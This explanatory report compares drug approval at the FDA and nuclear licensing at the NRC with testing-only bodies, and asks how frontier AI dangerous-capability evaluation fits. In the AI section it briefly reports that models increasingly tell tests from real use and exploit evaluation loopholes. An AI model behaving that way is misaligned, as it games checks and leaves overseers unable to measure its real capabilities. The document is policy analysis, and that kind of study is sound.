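# Test-and-approve agencies and testing-only laboratories, and which of them AI capability testing resembles

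## Who tests, who judges and who decides

A drug company in the United States may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, a system called premarket approval. Cars are subject to self-certification, which means the company itself declares that a new model meets the federal safety standards and can then sell it without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Both agencies keep some power once the product is on the market. The FDA oversees a drug for as long as anyone sells it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates* (2012), and NHTSA may order a recall of vehicles that violate its standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes.

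A test-and-approve agency, such as the FDA, is a public body that judges safety evidence and decides whether a product may go on sale. A testing-only body, such as a national measurement laboratory, measures or classifies products and reports the results. It has no say over sales, so the maker can go on selling a product even after the laboratory reports that it failed.

AI testing now raises the same questions about who does what. Companies and governments test AI models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Someone then has to judge what the results mean, and someone has to decide what to do about them.

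### The four steps

Any safety regime requires four steps. Someone sets a standard, such as how much protection a seat belt must give. Someone produces the evidence, someone judges it against the standard, and someone acts on the judgement by permitting the product, forbidding it, recalling it or leaving it alone. One body can carry out all four steps, but that is unusual.

| Step | New drug | New car |
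|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | FDA, under laws from Congress | NHTSA, in its federal safety standards |
| Producing the evidence | The drug company | The car company; later, laboratories under contract to NHTSA |
| Judging the evidence | FDA reviewers | The car company first; NHTSA engineers if a test car fails |
| Acting on the judgement | FDA approves or refuses | The car company sells; NHTSA can order a recall |

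A car company can start selling a car once it judges the results of its own crash tests to be good enough, but a drug company's judgment of its own trials has no legal force.

Separate organisations can also do the judging and the acting. When Congress set up federal regulation of workplace health in 1970, it put the rule-writers in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, and the health scientists in the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, part of a different department. Legislators thought research would go better there and politicians would interfere less. The institute assessed how dangerous a chemical was, and OSHA decided what employers had to do about it. But from 1976, OSHA's own standards staff did risk assessments as well, according to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*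 (1983).

In the European Union today, scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) write an opinion on whether a food ingredient is safe and send it to the officials who asked for it. EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* explains that those officials weigh the opinion alongside economic and political considerations before they decide on any legislation.

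### Approval agencies mostly read other people's tests

The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research. The term "test-and-approve" can therefore mislead, because the drug's maker does the testing. The company runs the laboratory and animal studies, asks the FDA for permission to experiment on people, runs the clinical trials and sends in the data. A team of agency physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then reviews the data and decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its known risks.

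The agency's power comes from the other three steps. It tells companies what evidence it will accept, it checks what they submit, and it can refuse approval. It generally asks for two well-designed clinical trials, so that a lucky or biased first result is not enough, though one convincing trial may do for a rare disease. Checking the submission takes judgement. The FDA acknowledges that it and the company may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that its own reviewers may disagree with one another. The decision also depends on what other treatments patients have. Reviewers may accept a side effect in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment that they would reject in a drug for a mild complaint.

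NHTSA is closer to the popular picture of a government tester. Its compliance office buys cars from ordinary dealerships, to get what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them, as NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes. NHTSA commissions these tests even though it approves nothing in advance, while the agency with the veto relies on the applicant's tests. An outsider who knows who ran a test therefore learns very little about who can stop a product.

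### Hazard, risk and the Red Book

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk". A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk is the likelihood that the harm will occur under particular conditions. For a contaminant in food, those conditions include how much of it is present and how often people eat it. EFSA's glossary entry on *hazard* makes this distinction. In the example from EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. A full account of risk also covers how severe the harm would be. Some expert bodies, including the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classify hazards and leave it to others to assess the risk.

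The standard account of how science relates to decisions in this field comes from the National Research Council's 1983 study, which regulators call the Red Book. American agencies had spent years in bitter disputes over saccharin, nitrites in food, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, and critics suspected that officials' wish to regulate, or not to, affected how they read the science. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, and the sponsors of a bill in the House of Representatives both proposed moving the scientific assessments out of the agencies. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed a committee of fourteen that included toxicologists, a law professor, a trade-union safety specialist and a chemical company's representative.

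The committee separated two activities. Risk assessment is the use of the available facts to work out what exposure to something does to people's health. Risk management is the choice of what to do, and it brings in engineering, money, social concerns and politics. For a chemical that might cause cancer, the National Research Council divided the assessment into four parts:

- hazard identification: whether the chemical causes cancer at all;
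- dose-response assessment: how the chance of cancer changes with the dose;
- exposure assessment: how much of it people take in;
- risk characterization: the resulting estimate of human risk, with its uncertainty.

Roughly speaking, assessment covers producing and interpreting the evidence, and management covers choosing an acceptable level of danger and acting on it.

The Red Book advised agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, but it advised against handing risk assessment to an outside organisation. People often misremember it as a call to put scientists and decision-makers in separate institutions. The committee surveyed agencies and found no clear evidence that separation produced better assessments. It had also seen separation cause problems in practice: scientists and regulators worked to different agendas, reports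 came late, and decision-makers had less chance to ask how uncertain an estimate was.

A deeper objection concerned gaps in the data. Suppose a regulator wants to know what dose of a chemical would give cancer to one rat in a million. Nobody can test this directly, because it would take millions of rats. Researchers instead give high doses to a manageable number of animals, count the tumours, and use a mathematical model to extend the curve down to low doses. The National Research Council reported three such estimates for dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen. The "one-hit" model gave a dose of 0.03 parts per billion, the "multistage" model 0.04 and the "multihit" model 2.7. The highest estimate is 90 times the lowest because of the choice of curve.

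When the science does not favour one curve, an assessor may well choose the cautious one to protect the public. This is reasonable, but it is a policy choice made in the supposedly scientific half of the process. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and counted 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where the assessor has to make a judgement about method, such as whether benign tumours count as evidence of cancer. If the assessors moved to a new organisation, they would still have to make these choices, and the new organisation would have to answer for them politically.

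The committee recommended changes to procedure. It said agencies should publish a written assessment before deciding, show which conclusions rest on science and which on policy, and have independent scientists review the assessment. It also said the government should fix its methods in advance through common guidelines, which would make it harder for an agency to use a cautious model on the chemicals it wants to restrict and a lenient one on the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency says in its history of the subject that it has built the book's principles into its practice. Europe's food system, in which EFSA assesses the risks and other officials decide, is much closer to the institutional split that the committee rejected.

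### Frontier models and dangerous capability lines

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or generating computer code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best performers on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model only if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a model can leave the category without being altered, because its competitors have improved. The label can also exclude a specialised model that has poor general scores but might still be dangerous in one field.

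Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks. A dangerous capability evaluation starts from a possible harm, typically a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, and testers ask how much closer the model would bring someone to causing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a ladder as an analogy. Every would-be attacker already has some of the rungs, the AI supplies a few more, and the rest are still missing. A high score on a biology exam does not show which rungs the model adds.

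Researchers call the addition "uplift", which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Measuring it properly requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the other tools. Such studies are scarce, and the paper finds that the existing ones, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples and missing control conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test can also miss a capability the model has.

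Even a perfect evaluation of this kind would measure something closer to a hazard than to a risk. It would show what a model could help a person do, but not how many people would try or how many of them the company's safeguards would stop.

A dangerous capability line is a stated level of ability beyond which extra safeguards or limits apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy containing such lines, and crossing one triggers tighter security and release controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's "High" line for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulators presume that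 a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number from its own records, but it cannot use them to determine whether assistance was "meaningful".

So someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a line, and companies have handled doubt about this in different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes three cases. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 model as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that line. Google assessed its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached the company's first line for weapons uplift. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two chemical and biological lines. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards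 to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is neither a pass nor a fail, but someone has to treat it as one or the other by the release date.

The resulting finding that a model has or has not crossed a line is a capability determination. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, gave the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who were to share a decision to go ahead with the company's board. The people who make these determinations have no common set of lines to apply. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul set a goal of defining the point at which risks become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has yet published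 a universally accepted definition.

The US government has begun to set its own threshold for models' hacking ability. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". He left that determination to the director of the National Security Agency. Developers take part voluntarily, and the section of the order that provides for this cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

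## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to start testing a new compound in people, and again, years later, to sell it. The US government's new cyber assessments, by contrast, are voluntary for AI developers.

### From the first volunteer to the decision

The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a fictional teaching case study, describes a small company that has nearly finished laboratory and animal work on a diabetes drug called lowagliflozin. The company's next step is to apply to the FDA to test the drug on people. The application covers the animal results, the manufacturing process and the plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object. If it does not, the trial may go ahead once an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board, also agrees.

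Phase 1 typically involves a few dozen people, often healthy ones, and establishes what doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it has any effect on the disease and to choose a dose. Phase 3 trials can involve thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The researchers usually assign patients to the groups at random, and neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment, so their hopes cannot influence the results. The trials on which the company bases its case for approval are called "pivotal" trials.

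The FDA influences these trials before they start. Its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, advises them to discuss their plans with the agency by the end of phase 2. The company should state in advance which outcome will count, such as average blood sugar after six months, and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that looked best.

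After the trials, the company submits a new drug application. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* explains that the application must include reports on all the company's studies of the drug, whatever they found. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and can refuse an incomplete one. If it accepts the application, the review team has six to ten months to reach a decision, according to the FDA. Applicants' fees help pay for reviews on this timetable.

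A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Companies submit records for individual patients as well as summaries, so the FDA's statisticians can repeat the company's calculations and try different ones. If a fifth of the patients on lowagliflozin dropped out of the trial, the company might assume that they would have done as well as those who stayed. An FDA statistician can instead assume that they did badly and check whether the drug still looks better than the placebo.

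Meanwhile, inspectors travel to the clinics that ran the trials and look for signs that anyone invented, altered or withheld data. Others inspect the factory that will make the drug. If a drug raises significant questions or is the first of its kind, the agency may also call an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow their advice.

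According to the FDA, each reviewer writes an evaluation with a recommendation, which goes to team leaders and then to division and office directors. The agency either approves the drug or sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong, and the company can run another trial and apply again. The reviewers who evaluate the evidence are therefore in the same chain of command as the officials who decide whether to approve the drug.

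### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Congress gave the FDA these powers in stages, after two disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. No law required the company to check that the mixture was safe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. But they did not have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days.

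The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for more data. Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that addressed both weaknesses in the 1938 law. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, and had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective.

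The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA's regulations add that an investigation must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The agency took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that two trials have not been legally required since 1997, when Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

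### How often a useless drug gets through

The statute does not specify a statistical pass mark. Held (2023) describes the usual standard as two independent trials, each statistically significant at a one-sided level of 0.025. A trial meets that level if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed no more than 2.5% of the time. The test is one-sided because it counts only results in the drug's favour.

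A useless drug therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. Garrett (2026), in *Doubling down on a single study approach to FDA approval*, warns that this protection disappears if only one of the two trials has to succeed. A useless drug would then pass about 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single trial.

The multiplication also assumes that the trials are independent, but Cytel's *FDA's New Default* notes that they may not be. Two trials with the same design can share a flaw. For instance, if a drug has a noticeable side effect, patients in both trials may guess that they are taking it and report feeling better. The FDA thinks two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. For a diabetes drug, one trial could enrol patients who rely on diet and exercise, and the other patients who already take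 two or three medicines.

Doctors and patients need to know the chance that a drug that passed is useless, which depends on what share of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter their pivotal trials, that 100 of them work, and that each trial has 90% power, meaning that it detects a working drug nine times in ten. If each drug must pass one trial, an average of 90 working drugs pass, along with 2.5% of the 900 useless ones, or 22.5. Useless drugs then make up 20% of those that pass. If each drug must pass two trials, an average of 81 working drugs and 0.56 useless ones pass, so the useless share falls to about 0.7%.

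The same calculation gives very different results if more or fewer of the drugs work to begin with.

| Share of drugs entering trials that work | False share of passes, one trial | False share of passes, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

A second trial also blocks some good drugs. In the 10% case, it stops about 22 useless drugs and nine that work. Whether this is a good trade is not a statistical question, because it depends on how much harm a useless drug does and how badly patients need a new one. The 0.025 level is a policy choice, much like the assumptions the National Research Council called "risk assessment policy". The FDA accepts more uncertainty for some severe or rare diseases without good treatments. It reports that many patients with such diseases would accept weaker evidence for earlier access.

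### One trial as the default

The FDA had been moving away from two trials for decades. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Yale researchers found that 80.6% of the drugs approved from 1995 to 1997 had two completed pivotal trials, compared with 52.8% of those approved from 2015 to 2017. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onwards.

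In February 2026 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence the official default for approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The confirmatory evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug acts, or results from similar drugs.

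Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic, putting the risk at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. But they argue that the risk matters most when companies test inert substances with no idea whether they will work. Companies now usually know what a drug does in the body and can measure biochemical changes along the way. Prasad and Makary therefore think modern drugs belong nearer the top row of the table. They add that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and that a second trial adds little if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment. The FDA may still require two trials if, for example, nobody is sure how the drug works.

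Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. But a drug like imatinib would pass almost any test. The number of trials matters more for drugs with modest benefits, where a lucky result can look the same as a real effect. Berry Consultants' *The rumored shift to a one trial standard for FDA substantial evidence* defends the old two-trial standard on the grounds that the FDA has rarely had to withdraw a drug because it did not work. This is some evidence for the standard, though doctors are less likely to notice a drug that does nothing than one that injures people.

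Much of the criticism concerned how the two officials made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asking whether the officials had consulted anyone. Pitts said the agency would usually publish draft guidance alongside such an announcement. Richard Pazdur, who had long run the FDA's cancer centre, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he left partly because of the policy and how the agency announced it. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable and said over half of approvals were already based on one trial plus supporting evidence. But he thought a short journal article could not cover all the details companies would need.

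Makary resigned in May. In July his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad, on cancer cell therapies and personalised treatments, did not set FDA policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The one-trial policy had a more formal basis by then, because the FDA had published the draft guidance in June and invited comments until 22 September.

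The draft describes two ways to get a drug approved with a single trial. A company can combine an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial that shows a large and consistent benefit on an outcome such as survival, and support it with early-phase data.

In the draft, the FDA also departs from a fixed pass mark. The right significance level for a highly persuasive trial depends on the prior probability that the drug works, before any trial results. When scientists understand little about the disease or the drug, the usual 0.025 may be too lenient. A looser level may be acceptable in some cases, such as rare-disease trials that cannot recruit many patients. The table shows why the prior matters. If only 10% of drugs work instead of 50%, a single trial with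 the same power would need a level of about 0.0028, roughly a ninth of the usual level, to keep the share of passes that are false at 2.7%.

Someone has to estimate that prior probability, and a company benefits from a high estimate. The draft gives no figures. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that companies ask for examples of when the agency would want a stricter or looser level. The law firm also thinks the new default could mean that the FDA has to justify any demand for a second trial.

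If a reviewer gives a drug a high prior probability because of promising early-phase results, and then also treats those results as confirmation of the trial, the reviewer has counted the same evidence twice.

### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 it stopped both early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed a larger dataset and found that patients on the high dose in one trial, Study 302, had declined more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial, Study 301, showed no such benefit. Biogen applied for approval. This was the situation Garrett warned about, because a company that can rely on whichever trial succeeded has to meet a much lower standard than one that has to succeed twice.

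In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. According to the FDA, ten members voted no and one was uncertain, largely because of the conflict with Study 301. Some members objected to being asked to consider the successful trial separately, RAPS reported. The FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" of an effect and called for another study, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

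Sylva Collins, the head of the FDA's biostatistics office, also recommended against approval, according to *Aduhelm's journey to approval was riddled with objections* in Becker's Hospital Review. But every other office that reviewed the application supported approval, BioPharma Dive reported, and so did Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the agency's drug centre.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes this as a laboratory finding or physical sign likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company has to continue testing, and the FDA can withdraw the drug more easily if the benefit does not appear. For aducanumab, the surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers believe contribute to Alzheimer's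 disease.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) pointed out that the advisers had not discussed this route at their meeting. The FDA said officials had considered it earlier in the drug's development and returned to it because of the conflicting trials. The law allowed them to do so, and patients had few alternatives. Still, the agency had asked its advisers whether the drug met one standard and then approved it under another.

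The approval also raised questions about the agency's independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer's Drug* criticises officials for meeting Biogen unusually often during the process. The FDA reviewed these contacts internally, and the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) cited the review in a staff report on the approval. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug largely to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

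### Judging and deciding in one agency

The main advantage of giving the FDA both jobs is that it can insist on better evidence. In 2026 it refused to approve a cancer drug from the company Replimune. According to BioSpace's *RFK Jr. defends Makary, claims pharma 'owns' Congress and media*, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told lawmakers that the agency had asked for a randomised trial, but Replimune had submitted a trial with no comparison group. He said every patient had also received another cancer drug, so reviewers could not tell which treatment had worked. A testing-only body could have reported this weakness but could not have stopped Replimune from selling the drug. Replimune's chief executive warned that the refusal would lead to job losses and manufacturing cuts.

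The FDA is also clearly responsible for its decisions. After the aducanumab approval, Congress knew which agency to question, and the internal memos showed what each official had recommended. If one organisation had judged the evidence and another had made the decision, each could have blamed the other.

The most direct harm comes from delay, since patients who would benefit from a drug have to wait for the trials and then the review. Officials also have an incentive to be cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and reporters can interview them, while people who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it would have helped. The aducanumab case shows that officials are not always cautious, especially when a disease has few treatments.

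Staff shortages can make the delays worse, because only the FDA can approve drugs for the American market. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

Political pressure is harder to measure. The FDA's leaders can influence both how the agency interprets evidence and how it acts on it. In a July statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Diana DeGette accused the agency's former leaders of putting ideology above science. She cited an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease, for which the FDA had reversed its position and demanded a new trial that some scientists and patient advocates considered unethical. The agency's power to insist on a better trial also allows it to change what it requires of a company.

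Frequent changes in leadership add to this uncertainty. On 30 November 2026 Kennedy named Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas as acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent post. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The written reviews provide some protection, because a statistician's objection stays on file even if senior officials overrule it.

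## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), much as a drug company needs approval from the FDA. FDA reviewers can count what happened to thousands of patients, but NRC reviewers rely mostly on calculations to decide whether a reactor that may exist only on paper is sufficiently unlikely to have a kind of accident that has hardly ever happened.

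### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's radiation, according to the NRC's history of its origins. The same five commissioners were responsible for both tasks, so a strict safety ruling could hold back the industry they were supposed to encourage.

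The AEC tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. In 1961 it put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a separate site. But the commissioners remained in charge of both, and public trust fell. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor specialists doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the AEC assumed.

Congress found that separating licensing from the AEC's other work was in the public interest (U.S. Code, 2008). President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The weapons and research programmes went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

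The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rulebook and licensing powers. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which the Act does not define. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when imposing requirements beyond that level.

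Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it left the NRC to both judge the evidence and make the decision, as the FDA does. Unlike the FDA's review, the NRC's safety review does not weigh benefits against dangers, and people living near a reactor, unlike patients, have not chosen to take the risk.

### From application to licence

The applicant submits a safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and analyzes a set of possible accidents. For a conventional water-cooled reactor, one of these is a break in the largest cooling pipe. The applicant assumes that an important piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment, and calculates how hot the fuel becomes. The metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. Engineers check their computer models against experiments on test rigs, which are often smaller than the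 real plant and heated by electricity, rather than by breaking a pipe in a working reactor.

NRC staff then question the applicant in writing, inspect its calculations and repeat some of them. For these confirmatory calculations, the staff build their own model of the reactor, usually in the NRC's software, and simulate the same accident. If the applicant predicts a peak of 1,800°F and the staff get 2,100°F, both results are under the limit, but someone has to explain the difference. The staff concentrate on calculations where the margin is small or the design is unusual. This resembles an FDA statistician reanalysing a company's trial data, and it has a similar weakness, because two models based on the same experiments can give the same wrong answer.

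The staff write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. It can examine the application and the staff's work, but like the FDA's advisory committees, it has no veto.

States, campaign groups and people who live near the site can also challenge an application at a hearing. They must raise a specific objection, called a contention, and support it with facts or expert opinion. A board of three administrative judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, hears the evidence and rules on it. A construction permit requires a hearing even if nobody objects. The NRC can grant the licence once the hearing issues are settled and the staff have made the necessary safety findings.

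A company can apply for permission to build a reactor and later for permission to operate it, or it can seek a combined licence for both. A designer can also ask the NRC to certify a design before anyone has chosen a site. Later applicants can use the design without reopening most questions about it.

### NuScale's small reactor

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, took this last route with a reactor small enough to build in a factory. Each module would produce 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth of a large reactor's output, and up to twelve modules would share one pool of water. The cooling water would circulate by natural convection, without pumps. NuScale applied at the end of December 2016, the NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, and the staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020.

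NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application, according to Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. Some of that would have gone on engineering and tests that any new reactor needs, so the total overstates the cost of regulation. But the review itself was laborious, with about 4,000 requests for information from the NRC by Dave and colleagues' count. NuScale redesigned the valves of its emergency cooling system during the review, so the staff had to review the affected parts again. NuScale and the NRC also argued about which accidents were "credible" enough to need a safeguard, because the rules did not clearly define the word.

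The advisory committee found a more serious problem in 2020. Reactor operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. If the water boils, the steam leaves most of the boron behind. Committee members worried that the condensed steam could collect outside the core during an accident and then flow back in, raising the power when the reactor should have been shut down. NuScale added small holes to an internal structure so that the water would mix. The committee recommended certification that July, more than three years after the review began.

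The NRC certifies a reactor design by issuing a regulation, so the public could comment on NuScale's design, but the NRC held no trial-like hearing. It published the certification in January 2023 and left three questions open for whoever applied to build the plant, including whether the steam generator tubes could withstand unstable water flow.

By then NuScale had moved on to a 77-megawatt version, which it submitted around New Year 2023 and the NRC approved in May 2025. Nobody has built the 50-megawatt design that the NRC certified. The first planned customer, a group of local utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project in November 2023, after the target price of the project's electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, largely because of higher construction costs and interest rates.

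### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The pipe-break analysis shows whether a reactor could withstand a particular accident. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a reactor would have an accident it could not withstand. Analysts list events that could start an accident, trace what might fail next, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a one in ten chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this path is:

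0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years.

But the generators may share a fault, such as bad fuel or a mistake by the same maintenance crew. If just one failure in 20 disables both, the estimated frequency more than triples, to about once in 147,000 years. Two drug trials with a common flaw pose the same problem, but a real reactor assessment covers thousands of paths.

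The AEC commissioned the first large-scale study of the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make the estimates (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The NRC published the final version in 1975. Rasmussen's team analysed two existing plants and estimated that a reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

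Critics attacked both the estimate and the comparison, and the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee reported in 1978 that Rasmussen's method was sound and useful. But it could not tell whether his accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it was sure he had understated the uncertainty in them. Data on some failures were scarce, and the team had struggled to model shared faults and human behaviour. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped relying on the study's overall risk estimate.

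That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while Rasmussen had drawn attention to small leaks and human error. Wellock writes that the accident restored the study's credibility. The accident supported Rasmussen's account of how accidents happen, but a single case could hardly confirm his estimate of their frequency.

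### The 1986 safety goals

In 1986 the NRC set two numerical safety goals for reactors. The first limits the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million a year. The second limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

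To check a plant against these goals, analysts must estimate how much radiation escapes, which way the wind blows and how fast people evacuate. The NRC therefore later adopted a simpler subsidiary figure of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A plant at that figure still meets the prompt-death goal if a given neighbour's chance of dying promptly after core damage is no more than 1 in 200, since 0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0000005. The goals guide the NRC's rule-making, but a plant can get a licence without proving that it meets them.

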